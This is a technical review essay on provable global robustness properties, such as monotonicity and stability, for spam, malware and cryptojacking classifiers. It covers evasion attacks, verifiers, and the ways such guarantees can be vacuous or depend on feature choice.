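# Verified Global Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers: Monotonicity, Stability and What They Cost

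## Evasion attacks and guarantees that hold for every input

A security classifier is a model that labels an input, such as an email, a PDF file, an Android app, a web page or a social media account, as malicious or benign. It learns the difference from labelled examples. Spammers and malware authors respond with evasion attacks, which change a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it benign. Most defences against evasion are supported by tests showing that specific attacks failed on specific examples. A smaller body of research aims to prove mathematically that a classifier's output follows a chosen rule for every possible input. Such a rule is called a global robustness property. For example, the rule might be that posting more links never makes a spam account look more benign to the classifier.

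### From a file to a verdict

A feature map first turns the file, message or account into a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For a Twitter account, these might be the number of followers, the account's age in days and the share of tweets that contain a link. For Android apps, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a common extractor that lists the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The detector then records a 1 or a 0 for each entry in a vocabulary fixed at training time.

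The model then computes a score F(x), a single real number, from the list. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) classify an input as malicious when F(x) is at least 0. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−F(x))), converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3.9 becomes about 0.98.

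Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign inputs, and a classifier flags 900 of the malicious ones and 200 of the benign ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 2%. Even with an FPR this low, most alarms can be false when malicious inputs are rare. If only 100 malicious inputs arrive among 10,000 benign ones, the same classifier raises 290 alarms, 200 of them false. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious inputs but also flags more benign ones, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the FPR at the same threshold.

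Most models in this field are sums. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to single features and outputs a number. A boosted ensemble adds the outputs of many trees. Training programs such as XGBoost build these trees one at a time, each new tree reducing the errors of the sum so far.

A toy ensemble of two trees shows how this works. The first tree returns −1.0 for any account with 100 or more followers. For accounts with fewer followers, it returns +1.5 if at least half of the tweets contain links, and +0.2 otherwise. The second tree returns +0.8 for accounts younger than 30 days and −0.6 for older ones. An account with 40 followers, links in 90% of its tweets and an age of 400 days scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so the ensemble classifies it as malicious.

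The score of a tree ensemble changes only where a feature crosses a threshold. The toy has one threshold on each of three features, so every possible account falls into one of eight boxes. All accounts in a box get the same score, so checking the eight boxes covers every account. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division to count how many boxes are sensitive to a chosen feature. But the number of boxes grows quickly. Chen and colleagues trained their baseline detector of Twitter spam accounts with ten trees, each at most five tests deep, on 15 features. These trees can hold 310 thresholds, which would make about 10²⁰ boxes if spread evenly over the features.

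A neural network passes the features through layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the common ReLU design, replaces a negative result with 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and two such units. The network outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for the input (0.5, 0.5).

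### Evasion by adding words

The simplest evasion attacks are against linear spam filters, which give positive weights to words that occur mostly in spam and negative weights to words that occur mostly in legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on Hotmail messages from before May 2004, set both to an FPR of 10%, and rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 is then enough to get half of all blocked spam past the filter. For example, if a pill advertisement scores 1.0 above the threshold and the sender pastes 30 words with an average weight of −0.034 under the unchanged text, the message scores 0.02 below the threshold and goes through.

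Lowd and Meek found that an attacker who could send test messages to a spam filter and see the results needed to add 30 words to a message to evade it. An attacker without that access, who chose words common in ordinary English text and rare in spam, needed 112 words against one filter and 149 against the other, provided the words came from the right text collection. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them.

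An additive attack adds content and removes nothing. Malware authors can use one because, as Herzog and colleagues show, the first layer of a standard neural malware detector is also a sum, in which features typical of benign apps can cancel evidence of malice that is still in the file.

The attacker doesn't have to keep such additions small. Much of the research on evasion grew out of image recognition, where the standard demonstration alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers work under that limit. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the streamer's side and tolerate the changes. Malware has to keep its function, but no person compares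 it with an earlier version. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that an earlier defence gave useful guarantees against edits of up to 128 bytes, while current attacks usually insert thousands.

### Local robustness and the test set

The usual guarantee concerns one input at a time. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if every x′ within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a proven radius a certificate and stresses that it concerns only stability. If the model is confidently wrong about x, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label to every input within that radius. The standard summary figure, certified robust accuracy, is therefore the share of test inputs that are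 both labeled correctly and certified at radius ε.

Gibert and colleagues built such a certificate for Windows programs. Their detector cuts a file into fixed-size chunks, labels each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. If the chunks are 512 bytes, for example, appending p bytes can affect at most ⌈p/512⌉ + 1 of them, so a "malicious" verdict holds as long as the malicious votes lead by at least that many. A file of 100,000 bytes has 196 chunks. If 180 of them vote malicious and 16 benign, the lead is 164, and the certificate covers every addition of up to 83,456 bytes.

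The guarantee covers only a limited amount of added content. One detector's certified accuracy was 95.8% against additions worth 1% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50%, and 0 when the addition was as large as the file, which an attacker can manage with almost no effort.

A certified share also depends on which inputs are in the test set. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small decision tree and two test sets drawn from the same data distribution, with points lying close to each other. The tree was robust on 70% of one set but only 40% of the other, because more points of the second set fell near the tree's boundaries. That example was constructed, but the effect also occurs in measurements. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) split 100 certification problems into two halves and compared how models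 ranked on each. Models that did well on one half tended to do well on the other for handwritten digits, but this link was weak for images of Martian frost.

Both examples still assume that future inputs resemble the test set, which is often untrue in security. Attackers cause part of the change. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and rework the code until no scanner flags it. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured the result on Android in *LAMDA*, training a boosted-tree detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The detector missed 1.7% of the malware among held-out apps from those two years and 64% among apps from 2018 to 2025. Its false positive rate stayed low throughout, so a defender watching only false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

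Evasion also gets easier as detectors age. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested an attack program that learns which harmless components to add to Android malware. The program evaded detection for 70% of malware from the detectors' training year and 95% of malware from three years later.

These Android figures measure detection and evasion, not certified shares. The direct evidence comes from images, where *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) found that the average certified radius fell sharply when the link between a digit's colour and its label changed between training and testing. A similar change in malware data would probably also shrink certified radii, though by how much is an open question.

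Chen and colleagues point out that an adversary can also search for novel starting samples where the local guarantee fails, without waiting for drift. In the toy ensemble, an account with 40 followers keeps its malicious label under any change of up to 20 followers, so a defender could certify it for that radius. A spammer who starts with 95 followers needs only five more to lose the label. Similarly, Lowd and Meek note in passing that a less blatant spam message needs fewer good words to get past a filter.

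### Statements about all inputs

Chen and colleagues define a global robustness property as a statement that holds for all inputs, written ∀x. φ(x), or for all pairs of inputs, written ∀x, x′. φ(x, x′). For single inputs, the statement could be that every account less than a day old that posts only links scores at least 0. The properties that matter most in this field concern pairs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that if two accounts differ only in their share of tweets with links, the account with the larger share never gets the lower score. Stability requires that if two inputs differ only in one chosen feature, their scores lie within a fixed distance of each other. Neither definition depends on a test set, so a classifier that satisfies one of these properties still satisfies it when the data drifts, and whatever input an attacker starts from.

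Chen and colleagues call global robustness strictly stronger than local robustness, which is right when both versions concern the same φ. But a classifier with some global property can still be vulnerable to small changes. A check of the toy ensemble's eight boxes confirms that it is monotone in all three features: more followers never raise the score, more links never lower it, and greater age never raises it. Yet our 400-day-old spammer can go from 40 followers to 100 and see the score fall from 0.9 to −1.6. Monotonicity allows this move but rules out evasion by adding links, and the value of that guarantee depends on what followers cost.

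Only a useless classifier, one that gives every input the same label, can guarantee that no small change ever alters the label. Any path of small steps from an input labelled malicious to one labelled benign must include two neighbouring steps with different labels. Some global properties avoid this problem by restricting the score instead of the label. The properties of Athavale and colleagues apply only where the classifier is confident, and Calzavara and colleagues describe a classifier that may return "no reliable prediction" near its boundaries. A property can still hold trivially. A classifier that labels everything malicious is perfectly stable, but its TPR and FPR are both 100%, so a guarantee should be reported with the classifier's detection figures.

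A global property also does not keep detection up to date. It constrains how the score changes when an attacker edits an input, but new malware that already scores below 0 evades detection without any edits. Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct feature strings in their later Android apps had never occurred in the training year. A detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores all of those strings, whether or not it is monotone.

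### Failed attacks, verifiers and construction

Failed attacks are the weakest kind of evidence that a classifier is robust. Defenders often harden a detector by retraining it on evasive samples, and *REPLICANT* shows how much the benefit depends on which edits the attacker can use. After 15 rounds of retraining against half of the available edits, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with that same half and 91.3% of the time with the full set. Failed attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, so the share of inputs that resist attack is never lower than the share with a proof, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes for image classifiers. In their results tables, Chen and colleagues entered a question mark when their attack found no violation of a property in a neural network, and a tick only when a model had a proof.

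A proof can come from a verifier, a program that searches for a counterexample, which is a concrete input or pair of inputs that breaks a given property of a model. If a complete search finds no counterexample, none exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts this with testing, which covers one input vector at a time. The search is much harder for pairs than for single inputs. According to Athavale and colleagues, verifiers for local robustness handle networks with thousands of units, while the previous best tool for their kind of global robustness handled at most 15. Their own tool handles networks with up to 500 units in a layer.

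Whether a guarantee holds also depends on the set of inputs it covers. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the small network above simplifies to the larger of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁, so raising either input never lowers the output. The same claim is false over all real numbers, because at x₁ = 0, raising x₂ from −1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Excluding negative values is harmless for features that count things, which can't be negative, but it has to be justified for other features.

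Verifiers can have bugs too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for certifying neural networks could issue false certificates that an attacker could exploit. Some relied on a numerical approximation that has no guarantee. To fix this, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof.

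Sometimes a model's structure makes the search unnecessary. In a linear model with no negative weights, raising feature i by an amount t changes the score by wᵢt, which cannot be negative, so the model is monotone for every input. Herzog and colleagues obtain the same property in a neural network with two design choices. For each position in an internal list of numbers, the network keeps only the largest value that any of the app's features produces there, so adding features can never lower a number in the list. The final layers, which turn that list into the score, are themselves monotone, so a larger number in the list never lowers the score. Without monotone final layers, an attacker could still lower the score by adding features. The designer must find a suitable structure for each property. According to Chen and colleagues, before 2021 researchers had managed to train classifiers for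 only two global properties, monotonicity and a form of small-change robustness in which the classifier may abstain.

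## Five global properties and what each one promises

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

The most direct global version of local robustness requires any two inputs x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε to get the same label. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement, because a chain of steps no longer than ε connects any two inputs. A smaller ε doesn't help, because it only adds steps to the chain.

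Yes-or-no features have the same problem if one flip counts as a small step, since any two Android apps described by 500 such features are at most 500 flips apart. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that avoid the problem by dividing the input space into categories and comparing inputs only within each one. They assume that a label changes only when a categorical attribute does. That assumption suits few security detectors, because numerical features such as an account's age or its share of tweets with links often determine the label.

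A useful classifier can therefore satisfy only a weaker property. The property can restrict the direction in which a feature changes, or limit how far the score moves without requiring the label to stay the same. It can apply only to inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence, or allow the classifier to decline to label some inputs.

### Declining to answer near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra label, ⊥, which means that the network abstains. A network is globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. Regions with different real labels are therefore at least ε apart.

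For a detector with a single score F, let K be a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steeply the score can change, so that |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. The detector abstains whenever F(x) lies between −Kε/2 and Kε/2. If it calls one input malicious and another benign, their scores differ by more than Kε, so the inputs are more than ε apart. With many classes, the network abstains if a rival class could catch up with the winning class when the winner's score falls, and the rival's rises, by as much as K allows.

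The method works only if K is small. Leino and colleagues compute K by multiplying bounds for the separate layers. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the product was more than ten million for an ordinary network. They then trained a network with the abstention rule built in and a penalty for every training image on which it abstained, and K fell to 15.8. The underlying network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly, but only 58.4% were both correct and certified, because the network abstained on the remaining 18.6%.

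A security system also has to decide what to do with a file that gets ⊥. If it lets such files through, an attacker only needs to reach the strip, which the guarantee doesn't prevent. If it blocks them, malware that started with a malicious label needs a change larger than ε to get through, but malware already in the strip may need only a tiny one. Blocking also turns benign files in the strip into false alarms. The definition also allows a network that outputs ⊥ for every file.

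### Monotonicity

Chen and colleagues define five properties for security classifiers, none of which needs an extra label. Monotonicity in a feature j is the statement

∀x, x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

Monotonicity means that raising a given feature while all others stay fixed never lowers the classifier's score. For features that cost money to increase, such as a Twitter account's follower count, the defender can instead require that more followers never raise the score.

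If the classifier is monotone in feature j, the detector flags x, and the attacker only raises feature j, then F(x′) ≥ F(x) ≥ 0, so the detector still flags x′. The same holds when the classifier is monotone in several features and the attacker raises all of them, because the changes can be applied one at a time. The guarantee doesn't depend on a constant or a confidence threshold, so a malicious file that scores 0.01 has the same protection as one that scores 10.

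Monotonicity protects against changes in only one direction, though. In the toy ensemble of two trees, adding links never lowers the score, but our spammer with 40 followers and a 400-day-old account can cut the share of tweets with links from 90% to 10%. The score then drops from 0.9 to −0.4 and the account passes. How much this matters depends on how much a spammer loses by posting fewer links.

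### Stability and small neighbourhood

Some features an attacker can set to almost any value, in either direction, with little time, effort or money. Chen and colleagues call these low-cost features, and the number of tweets is one of them. For such a feature j, stability with constant c is the statement

∀x, x′: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

If feature j is stable with constant c, changing it alone moves the score by at most c, however large the change. The limit is the same for going from 3 tweets to 30,000 as for going from 3 to 4. If k features are each stable with constant c, an attacker who changes all k can move the score by at most kc.

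The formula for stability is nearly the same as one used in fairness research. *REGLO*, a method by Fu, Wang and colleagues for repairing trained networks, treats individual fairness as a special case of global robustness. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Replacing gender with tweet counts gives stability.

The strength of the property depends on c. Chen and colleagues set c to 8 on their two Twitter datasets, one of spam accounts and one of spam links. A score of +4 is a confidence of 0.982, and a score of −4 is a confidence of 0.018, so a classifier can satisfy 8-stability even if changing one feature takes an account from near-certain spam to near-certain legitimate. The bound still excludes some classifiers. Their verifier found that an ordinary XGBoost detector on the same data violates it, so one low-cost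 feature can move that detector's score by more than 8. But the bound guarantees that such a change can't overturn a malicious verdict only for inputs that score 8 or higher, a confidence of 0.9997.

With c = 2, every input that scores at least 2, or 0.88 in confidence, stays malicious after any change to one stable feature. To withstand changes to two features, the score has to be at least 4. The account detector has eight low-cost features, so an attacker who edits all of them could lower the score by up to 16 points even at this stricter setting. Chen and colleagues trained a version with c = 2, with some loss in detection.

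Small neighbourhood covers a different kind of move, in which every feature changes a little. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of feature i, and let d(x, x′) be the largest value of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/σᵢ over all features. The property, for a chosen ε and c, is

∀x, x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε.

Dividing by σᵢ puts features with different units on one scale. If account age has a standard deviation of 400 days, ε = 0.1 allows it to change by up to 40 days while every other feature changes by up to a tenth of its own standard deviation.

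The formula resembles the slope bound behind abstention, but a slope bound requires almost identical inputs to have almost identical scores. A decision tree can't meet that requirement because its score jumps at each threshold. Small neighbourhood allows scores to differ by the full c·ε however close the two inputs are, so a tree ensemble can satisfy it if its jumps are small enough.

The allowed change in score is often large. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 and c = 50, so the score may move by 5. For spam links, they chose ε = 1.5 and c = 10, so the score may move by 15, and only a score of 15 or more (a confidence of about 0.9999997) is safe from a reversal. The allowed changes also add up over successive steps, so two moves of a tenth of a standard deviation each may shift an account's score by 10.

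### High confidence and redundancy

A defender could insist that low-cost features never affect the verdict at all. A classifier satisfies this if it ignores them, but it then loses evidence that is useful whenever attackers haven't bothered to fake it. On spam links, a tree ensemble trained without the low-cost features caught only 79.9% of the spam. The high-confidence property is a compromise. Given a set J of low-cost features and a threshold δ, it states

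∀x, x′: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside J, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0,

where g is the sigmoid function that turns a score into a confidence. Low-cost features may tip a doubtful case either way, but they can't rescue an input that the classifier is already sure about. Chen and colleagues use δ = 0.98. The corresponding score is g⁻¹(0.98) = ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 ≈ 3.89.

They train for this property indirectly, through a bound on how far the score can drop:

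∀x, x′: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside J, then F(x) − F(x′) ≤ g⁻¹(δ).

The bound implies the high-confidence property. If g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x) ≥ g⁻¹(δ) because g is increasing, so a drop of at most g⁻¹(δ) leaves F(x′) ≥ 0. The converse fails because a score can fall from 10 to 1, which may exceed the bound, without changing the label.

The bound on drops also limits rises, because it covers all pairs and one can swap x and x′. It is therefore stability with c = 3.89 for the changes J permits. This probably explains why every classifier that Chen and colleagues trained for high confidence on Twitter data was also 8-stable. Stability guarantees high confidence only if its constant is 3.89 or less. Their 8-stable account detector failed the high-confidence check, and even a constant of 4 would be slightly too large to guarantee the property.

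The formula lets the attacker change every feature in J at once, but in the Twitter experiments the attacker may change any one low-cost feature but not several together. The verified guarantee therefore doesn't cover a spammer who shortens the profile description and also posts fewer links, though neither edit is hard.

Redundancy narrows that gap. The defender sorts low-cost features into groups, and the property is that

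For all x and x′ that differ only in low-cost features, if g(F(x)) ≥ δ and x and x′ agree on every feature of at least one group, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

An attacker has to change features in every group to overturn a confident verdict. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues made four groups: the lengths of the user name and profile description, two counts of tweets, two ratios of tweets with links, and two ratios of tweets that mention other users. They required the property for every pair of groups, so changing only one group cannot overturn a confident verdict. The guarantee therefore covers a spammer who rewrites the links in any way, but not one who also changes the number of tweets.

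Chen and colleagues call redundancy strictly stronger than high confidence. This is true if high confidence covers changes to only one feature at a time, because each such change affects a single feature group, and redundancy already covers that case. Read literally, however, the high-confidence formula covers changes to any combination of low-cost features, including combinations that span every group, so it implies redundancy. Anyone comparing two verified detectors needs to know which version the verifier checked.

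Athavale and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and small input changes. They define confidence as the probability of whichever label wins, so a benign verdict can be confident too. Their 2024 definition requires that if x has confidence above a threshold, every input within ε of x gets the same label. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues added a weaker, symmetric version, which requires two inputs within ε of each other to share a label only when both are confident.

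One of their examples shows that the symmetric property can hold when the original fails. The classifier has a single feature and F(x) = x, with a threshold of 0.75 and ε = 1.5. An input is confident when it lies more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from zero, so confident inputs with opposite labels are more than 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2 apart and the symmetric property holds. The original property fails because 1.1 is confidently positive, while −0.4, only 1.5 away, is negative with a confidence of 0.6. The original property always implies the symmetric one at the same or any higher threshold.

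The symmetric version makes sense if a person reviews the low-confidence cases, and it is easier to prove. On a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, the 2026 verifier proved the symmetric property for changes of 0.01 per reading at a threshold of 0.9, but ran out of time on the original property. At a threshold of 0.6, it found a counterexample even to the symmetric one. The symmetric version is little help for a malware detector that acts alone, since the detector still lets through a file that it classifies as benign with a confidence of only 0.6. The high-confidence property of Chen and colleagues is closer to the original in this respect, because it requires x′ to still be classified as malicious, however narrowly.

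### Rescaling the scores

The calculations from here on follow from the definitions and are not experimental results. Dividing every score of a classifier by 100 changes no signs, so the verdicts, TPR and FPR stay the same. But an 8-stable classifier becomes 0.08-stable. The attacker's position has not changed, since an account that scored 4 and could fall to −4 now scores 0.04 and can fall to −0.04.

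The toy ensemble shows that rescaling a detector's scores can change whether the high-confidence property holds, even though every verdict stays the same. The ensemble's highest possible score is 2.3, a confidence of 0.91. No account reaches 0.98, so the property holds whichever features the attacker controls. If every leaf value is multiplied by ten, our spammer scores 9, far above the 3.89 that corresponds to 0.98. Cutting links still takes the account below zero, to −4, so the property no longer holds.

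Multiplying the scores by a positive constant preserves monotonicity because it never reverses an inequality between two scores. It also preserves abstention. For example, dividing F by 100 also divides K by 100, so the strip in which the network abstains does not move.

Chen and colleagues could have met all four of their requirements for one dataset by rescaling a model they had already trained. The task is to detect cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. They required monotonicity and 0.1-stability in all seven of the detector's features, high confidence at 0.98, and small neighbourhood with ε = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Their monotone XGBoost model failed the stability and small-neighbourhood checks. Its scores are bounded, so dividing its leaf values by a large enough constant would put every score within an interval of width 0.1 or less.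 The model would then meet all four requirements with its verdicts unchanged, at an FPR of 0.3%. The classifier they trained to meet all four had an FPR of 3.2%.

The usual loss function penalises low-confidence scores on examples that the classifier gets right, so training tends not to shrink scores unless a constraint forces it to, as a constraint of 0.1 per feature does.

### Guarantees that apply to no input

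Any classifier that has seven features, each 0.1-stable, and uses both labels satisfies the high-confidence property without protecting any input. Two inputs differ in at most seven features, so their scores differ by at most 0.7. Because the classifier uses both labels, at least one input scores 0 or higher and at least one scores below 0, so every score lies within 0.7 of zero. The confidence therefore stays between 0.33 and 0.67 and never reaches the 0.98 at which the property applies.

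Chen and colleagues report that their 0.1-stable cryptojacking detector also satisfies high confidence, and they present cases like this as evidence that training for one property can yield another. But the detector satisfies high confidence because the property's condition is never met. Their monotone XGBoost model passed the same check for a better reason. Its trees never use the one low-cost feature, a test for certain hash functions, so changing that feature can't alter the model's score.

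The 0.1-stability property rules out some attacks. A page that scores 0.3 stays classified as malicious however an attacker changes up to three of its features. The strength of this guarantee depends on how many malicious pages score well above 0.1 on a scale that ends at 0.7.

A 2024 result from Athavale and colleagues looks vacuous too. They verified a small network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, and reported that it is robust for all input distances when its confidence is at least 0.75, with counterexamples below 0.7. If "all input distances" is meant literally, any applicant classified with a confidence of at least 0.75 must have the same label as every other possible applicant. But the counterexamples show that the network uses both labels, so no applicant can reach 0.75. Their tests covered distances from 0.001 to 1.0, so this conclusion is certain only if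 a distance of 1.0 spans the whole input space.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a confidence condition can make low-confidence networks "vacuously safe". They respond that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that separate research addresses the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. That is reasonable for networks in general, but it doesn't help someone reading a table of verified properties, because low confidence doesn't show up in the detection figures. For example, the 0.1-stable cryptojacking detector caught every malicious page in the test set with an FPR of 0.3%, and neither figure shows how confident it was.

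### Counting the malicious inputs a property protects

The protected share summarizes a guarantee better than a constant or a tick in a table does. It is the fraction of all malicious test inputs that the classifier flags and would still flag after any change the property covers. Each property's definition gives a lower bound on this share.

| Property | Changes covered | Malicious inputs certain to stay flagged |
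|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | any move of the chosen features in the specified direction | all with F(x) ≥ 0 |
| Stability, constant c | any new values for k stable features | those with F(x) ≥ kc |
| High confidence, δ = 0.98 | any new values for low-cost features, or for only one of them, depending on the version | those with F(x) ≥ 3.89 |
| Redundancy, δ = 0.98 | any new values for low-cost features that leave one group alone | those with F(x) ≥ 3.89 |
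| Small neighbourhood | a change of up to ε standard deviations in every feature | those with F(x) ≥ cε |
| Abstention, if ⊥ also counts as flagged | any change of total size up to ε | those with F(x) > Kε/2 |

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious accounts, of which 700 score at least 2, 450 score at least 3.89 and 60 score at least 8. Monotonicity protects 90% of the malicious accounts against changes in the specified direction, and the high-confidence property protects 45%. Stability protects 70% against a change to one feature if c is 2, and 6% if c is 8. Dividing both the scores and c by 100 leaves the stability shares unchanged, but dividing only the scores lowers them because the guarantee is then weaker.

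These figures are lower bounds because a property has to allow for the worst pair of inputs anywhere. In the toy ensemble, the link ratio is stable with c = 1.3. A ten-day-old account with 40 followers and few links scores 1.0, which is below 1.3, so stability gives no guarantee for it. But changing the links can only raise its score, to 2.3. A verifier that fixes x and searches only over x′ would count this account as protected.

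Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, define a robustness measure as the proportion, among inputs above a confidence threshold, whose label stays the same under every permitted change. Their method splits the input space into boxes on which the score is constant and computes lower and upper bounds on this proportion that tighten as it runs.

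A security evaluation would need to change two things about Zhao and colleagues' measure. First, they count over the whole input space, most of which no attacker's file will ever occupy, whereas a defender cares about malicious inputs that occur. Second, they divide by the number of confident inputs, so a detector that is confident about only ten of 1,000 malicious files, and robust on those ten, would score 100% while protecting 1% of the files.

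*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) reports the smallest margin between the top score and the runner-up above which a network is globally robust. This is more informative than checking whether the network is robust at a margin fixed in advance. But the threshold is in units of score, so it shrinks when the scores do, and a reader also needs to know how many malicious inputs have a margin above it.

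The protected share depends on a test set, a dependence that global properties were supposed to avoid. The theorem still holds for every input, but the proportion of new malicious files that score high enough for it to apply can change. If malware drifts towards lower scores, the protected share falls, so a defender would have to recompute the share on fresh samples, just as with the TPR.

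## Deciding which features an attacker can change, and in which direction

A proof about a classifier applies to its numeric features, but an attacker edits a file or an account. For example, monotonicity in the number of imported functions protects a real system only if the attacker's edits never lower that number and affect the other features as the property assumes. A verifier can't check these assumptions because it works only on the features, so the defender has to justify them from knowledge of how malware works or what a Twitter account costs.

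### How an edit reaches the features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real files the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. For software, there is usually no procedure that turns a chosen feature list back into a working program, so an attacker who changes one feature often changes others as well. To add a system call to an Android app, for example, the attacker also has to insert valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. The paper calls these extra changes side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and inserting the same code can cause different side effects in different apps.

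Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on a real file can exist only if an attack exists on its feature list, within the feature changes that real edits allow. So if no allowed change to the features flips a verdict, no real edit flips it either. This holds only if the allowed changes include everything a real edit can do, including its side effects. If the defender leaves some of these out, the proof is still correct for the changes it covers, but a real attack may succeed. Adding changes that no real edit can make lowers the detector's accuracy without stopping any more real attacks.

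Additive attacks are easiest to cover on Android. Herzog and colleagues call features set-shaped when the extractor outputs a set of strings whose order carries no information. Code added to an app adds strings to that set and removes none. Its side effects also only add strings, as long as merging the code doesn't rename something already there, so a monotone detector covers them without anyone having to predict them. In Windows programs, only some of the usual features, such as imported functions, are set-shaped. Byte histograms and header values are not, and attackers also pack programs and rename their sections.

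Defenders who skip this analysis can harden a detector against the wrong attacks. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports that detectors hardened against mathematically convenient feature changes sometimes remained vulnerable to real attacks. Much of this weakness disappeared when the simulated attacks held conserved features fixed. These are features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. A standard statistical method for selecting features did not find the conserved ones.

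### Sorting features by the direction of easy change

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, did this analysis by hand for Windows programs. They started from about 200,000 Boolean features, which earlier researchers had taken from reports by VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files and runs them in a sandbox. For each kind of feature, they asked which changes are cheap and don't risk breaking the malware. There are four possible answers:

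- The attacker can't easily change the feature.
- The attacker can easily turn it on but not off.
- The attacker can easily turn it off but not on.
- The attacker can set it to either value.

A monotone classifier can safely use every kind of feature except the last, which Incer and colleagues dropped. If a feature is easy for an attacker to turn off, swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 turns that change into an increase.

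An attacker can easily import a library and never use it, but removing one usually means finding another way to do what it did. Incer and colleagues started with separate features for libraries that a program imports statically, through a list in the file, and dynamically, while it runs. An attacker can easily replace a static import with a dynamic one, which turns the static feature off. They therefore merged the two into a single feature per library, which stays on after the swap.

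Anyone can strip a code signature from a file, but a malware author can't easily get one from a trusted company such as Microsoft. Incer and colleagues set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing, so an attacker can easily raise it but not lower it. They also restricted which signers counted, since an attacker can create a new key and sign with it. They kept only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, then checked each by hand.

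Mutex names belong to the last group. A mutex is a named lock, which some malware takes when it first infects a machine to avoid infecting it twice. The name helps identify known malware, but the malware's author can change it at will.

Incer and colleagues kept eight of the 13 feature categories: digital signatures, static imports, dynamic imports, file operations, processes, registry operations, packer detection and some results from other heuristic tools. They omitted mutexes, network addresses, header metadata, general file properties such as section hashes, and sequences of Windows system calls. About 100,000 features remained, and the restricted monotone detector's detection rate was roughly 13 percentage points lower than an ordinary detector's.

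An attacker can also remove a sequence feature by adding code, without deleting anything. For example, if a feature records that a program calls function A and then immediately function B, inserting a harmless call between the two turns the feature off.

Incer and colleagues re-encoded some of the features they kept. They replaced the separate features for packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents, with one that is on if any packer is present, because an attacker can switch from one packer to another. They also turned counts of file operations into thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra operations can never turn off. However, their list of the most-used features includes names such as FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4, which look like ranges. If that feature is on only for programs that write between two and four files, an attacker can turn it off by writing a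 few more, and the guarantee fails. The names may just be left over from the earlier data.

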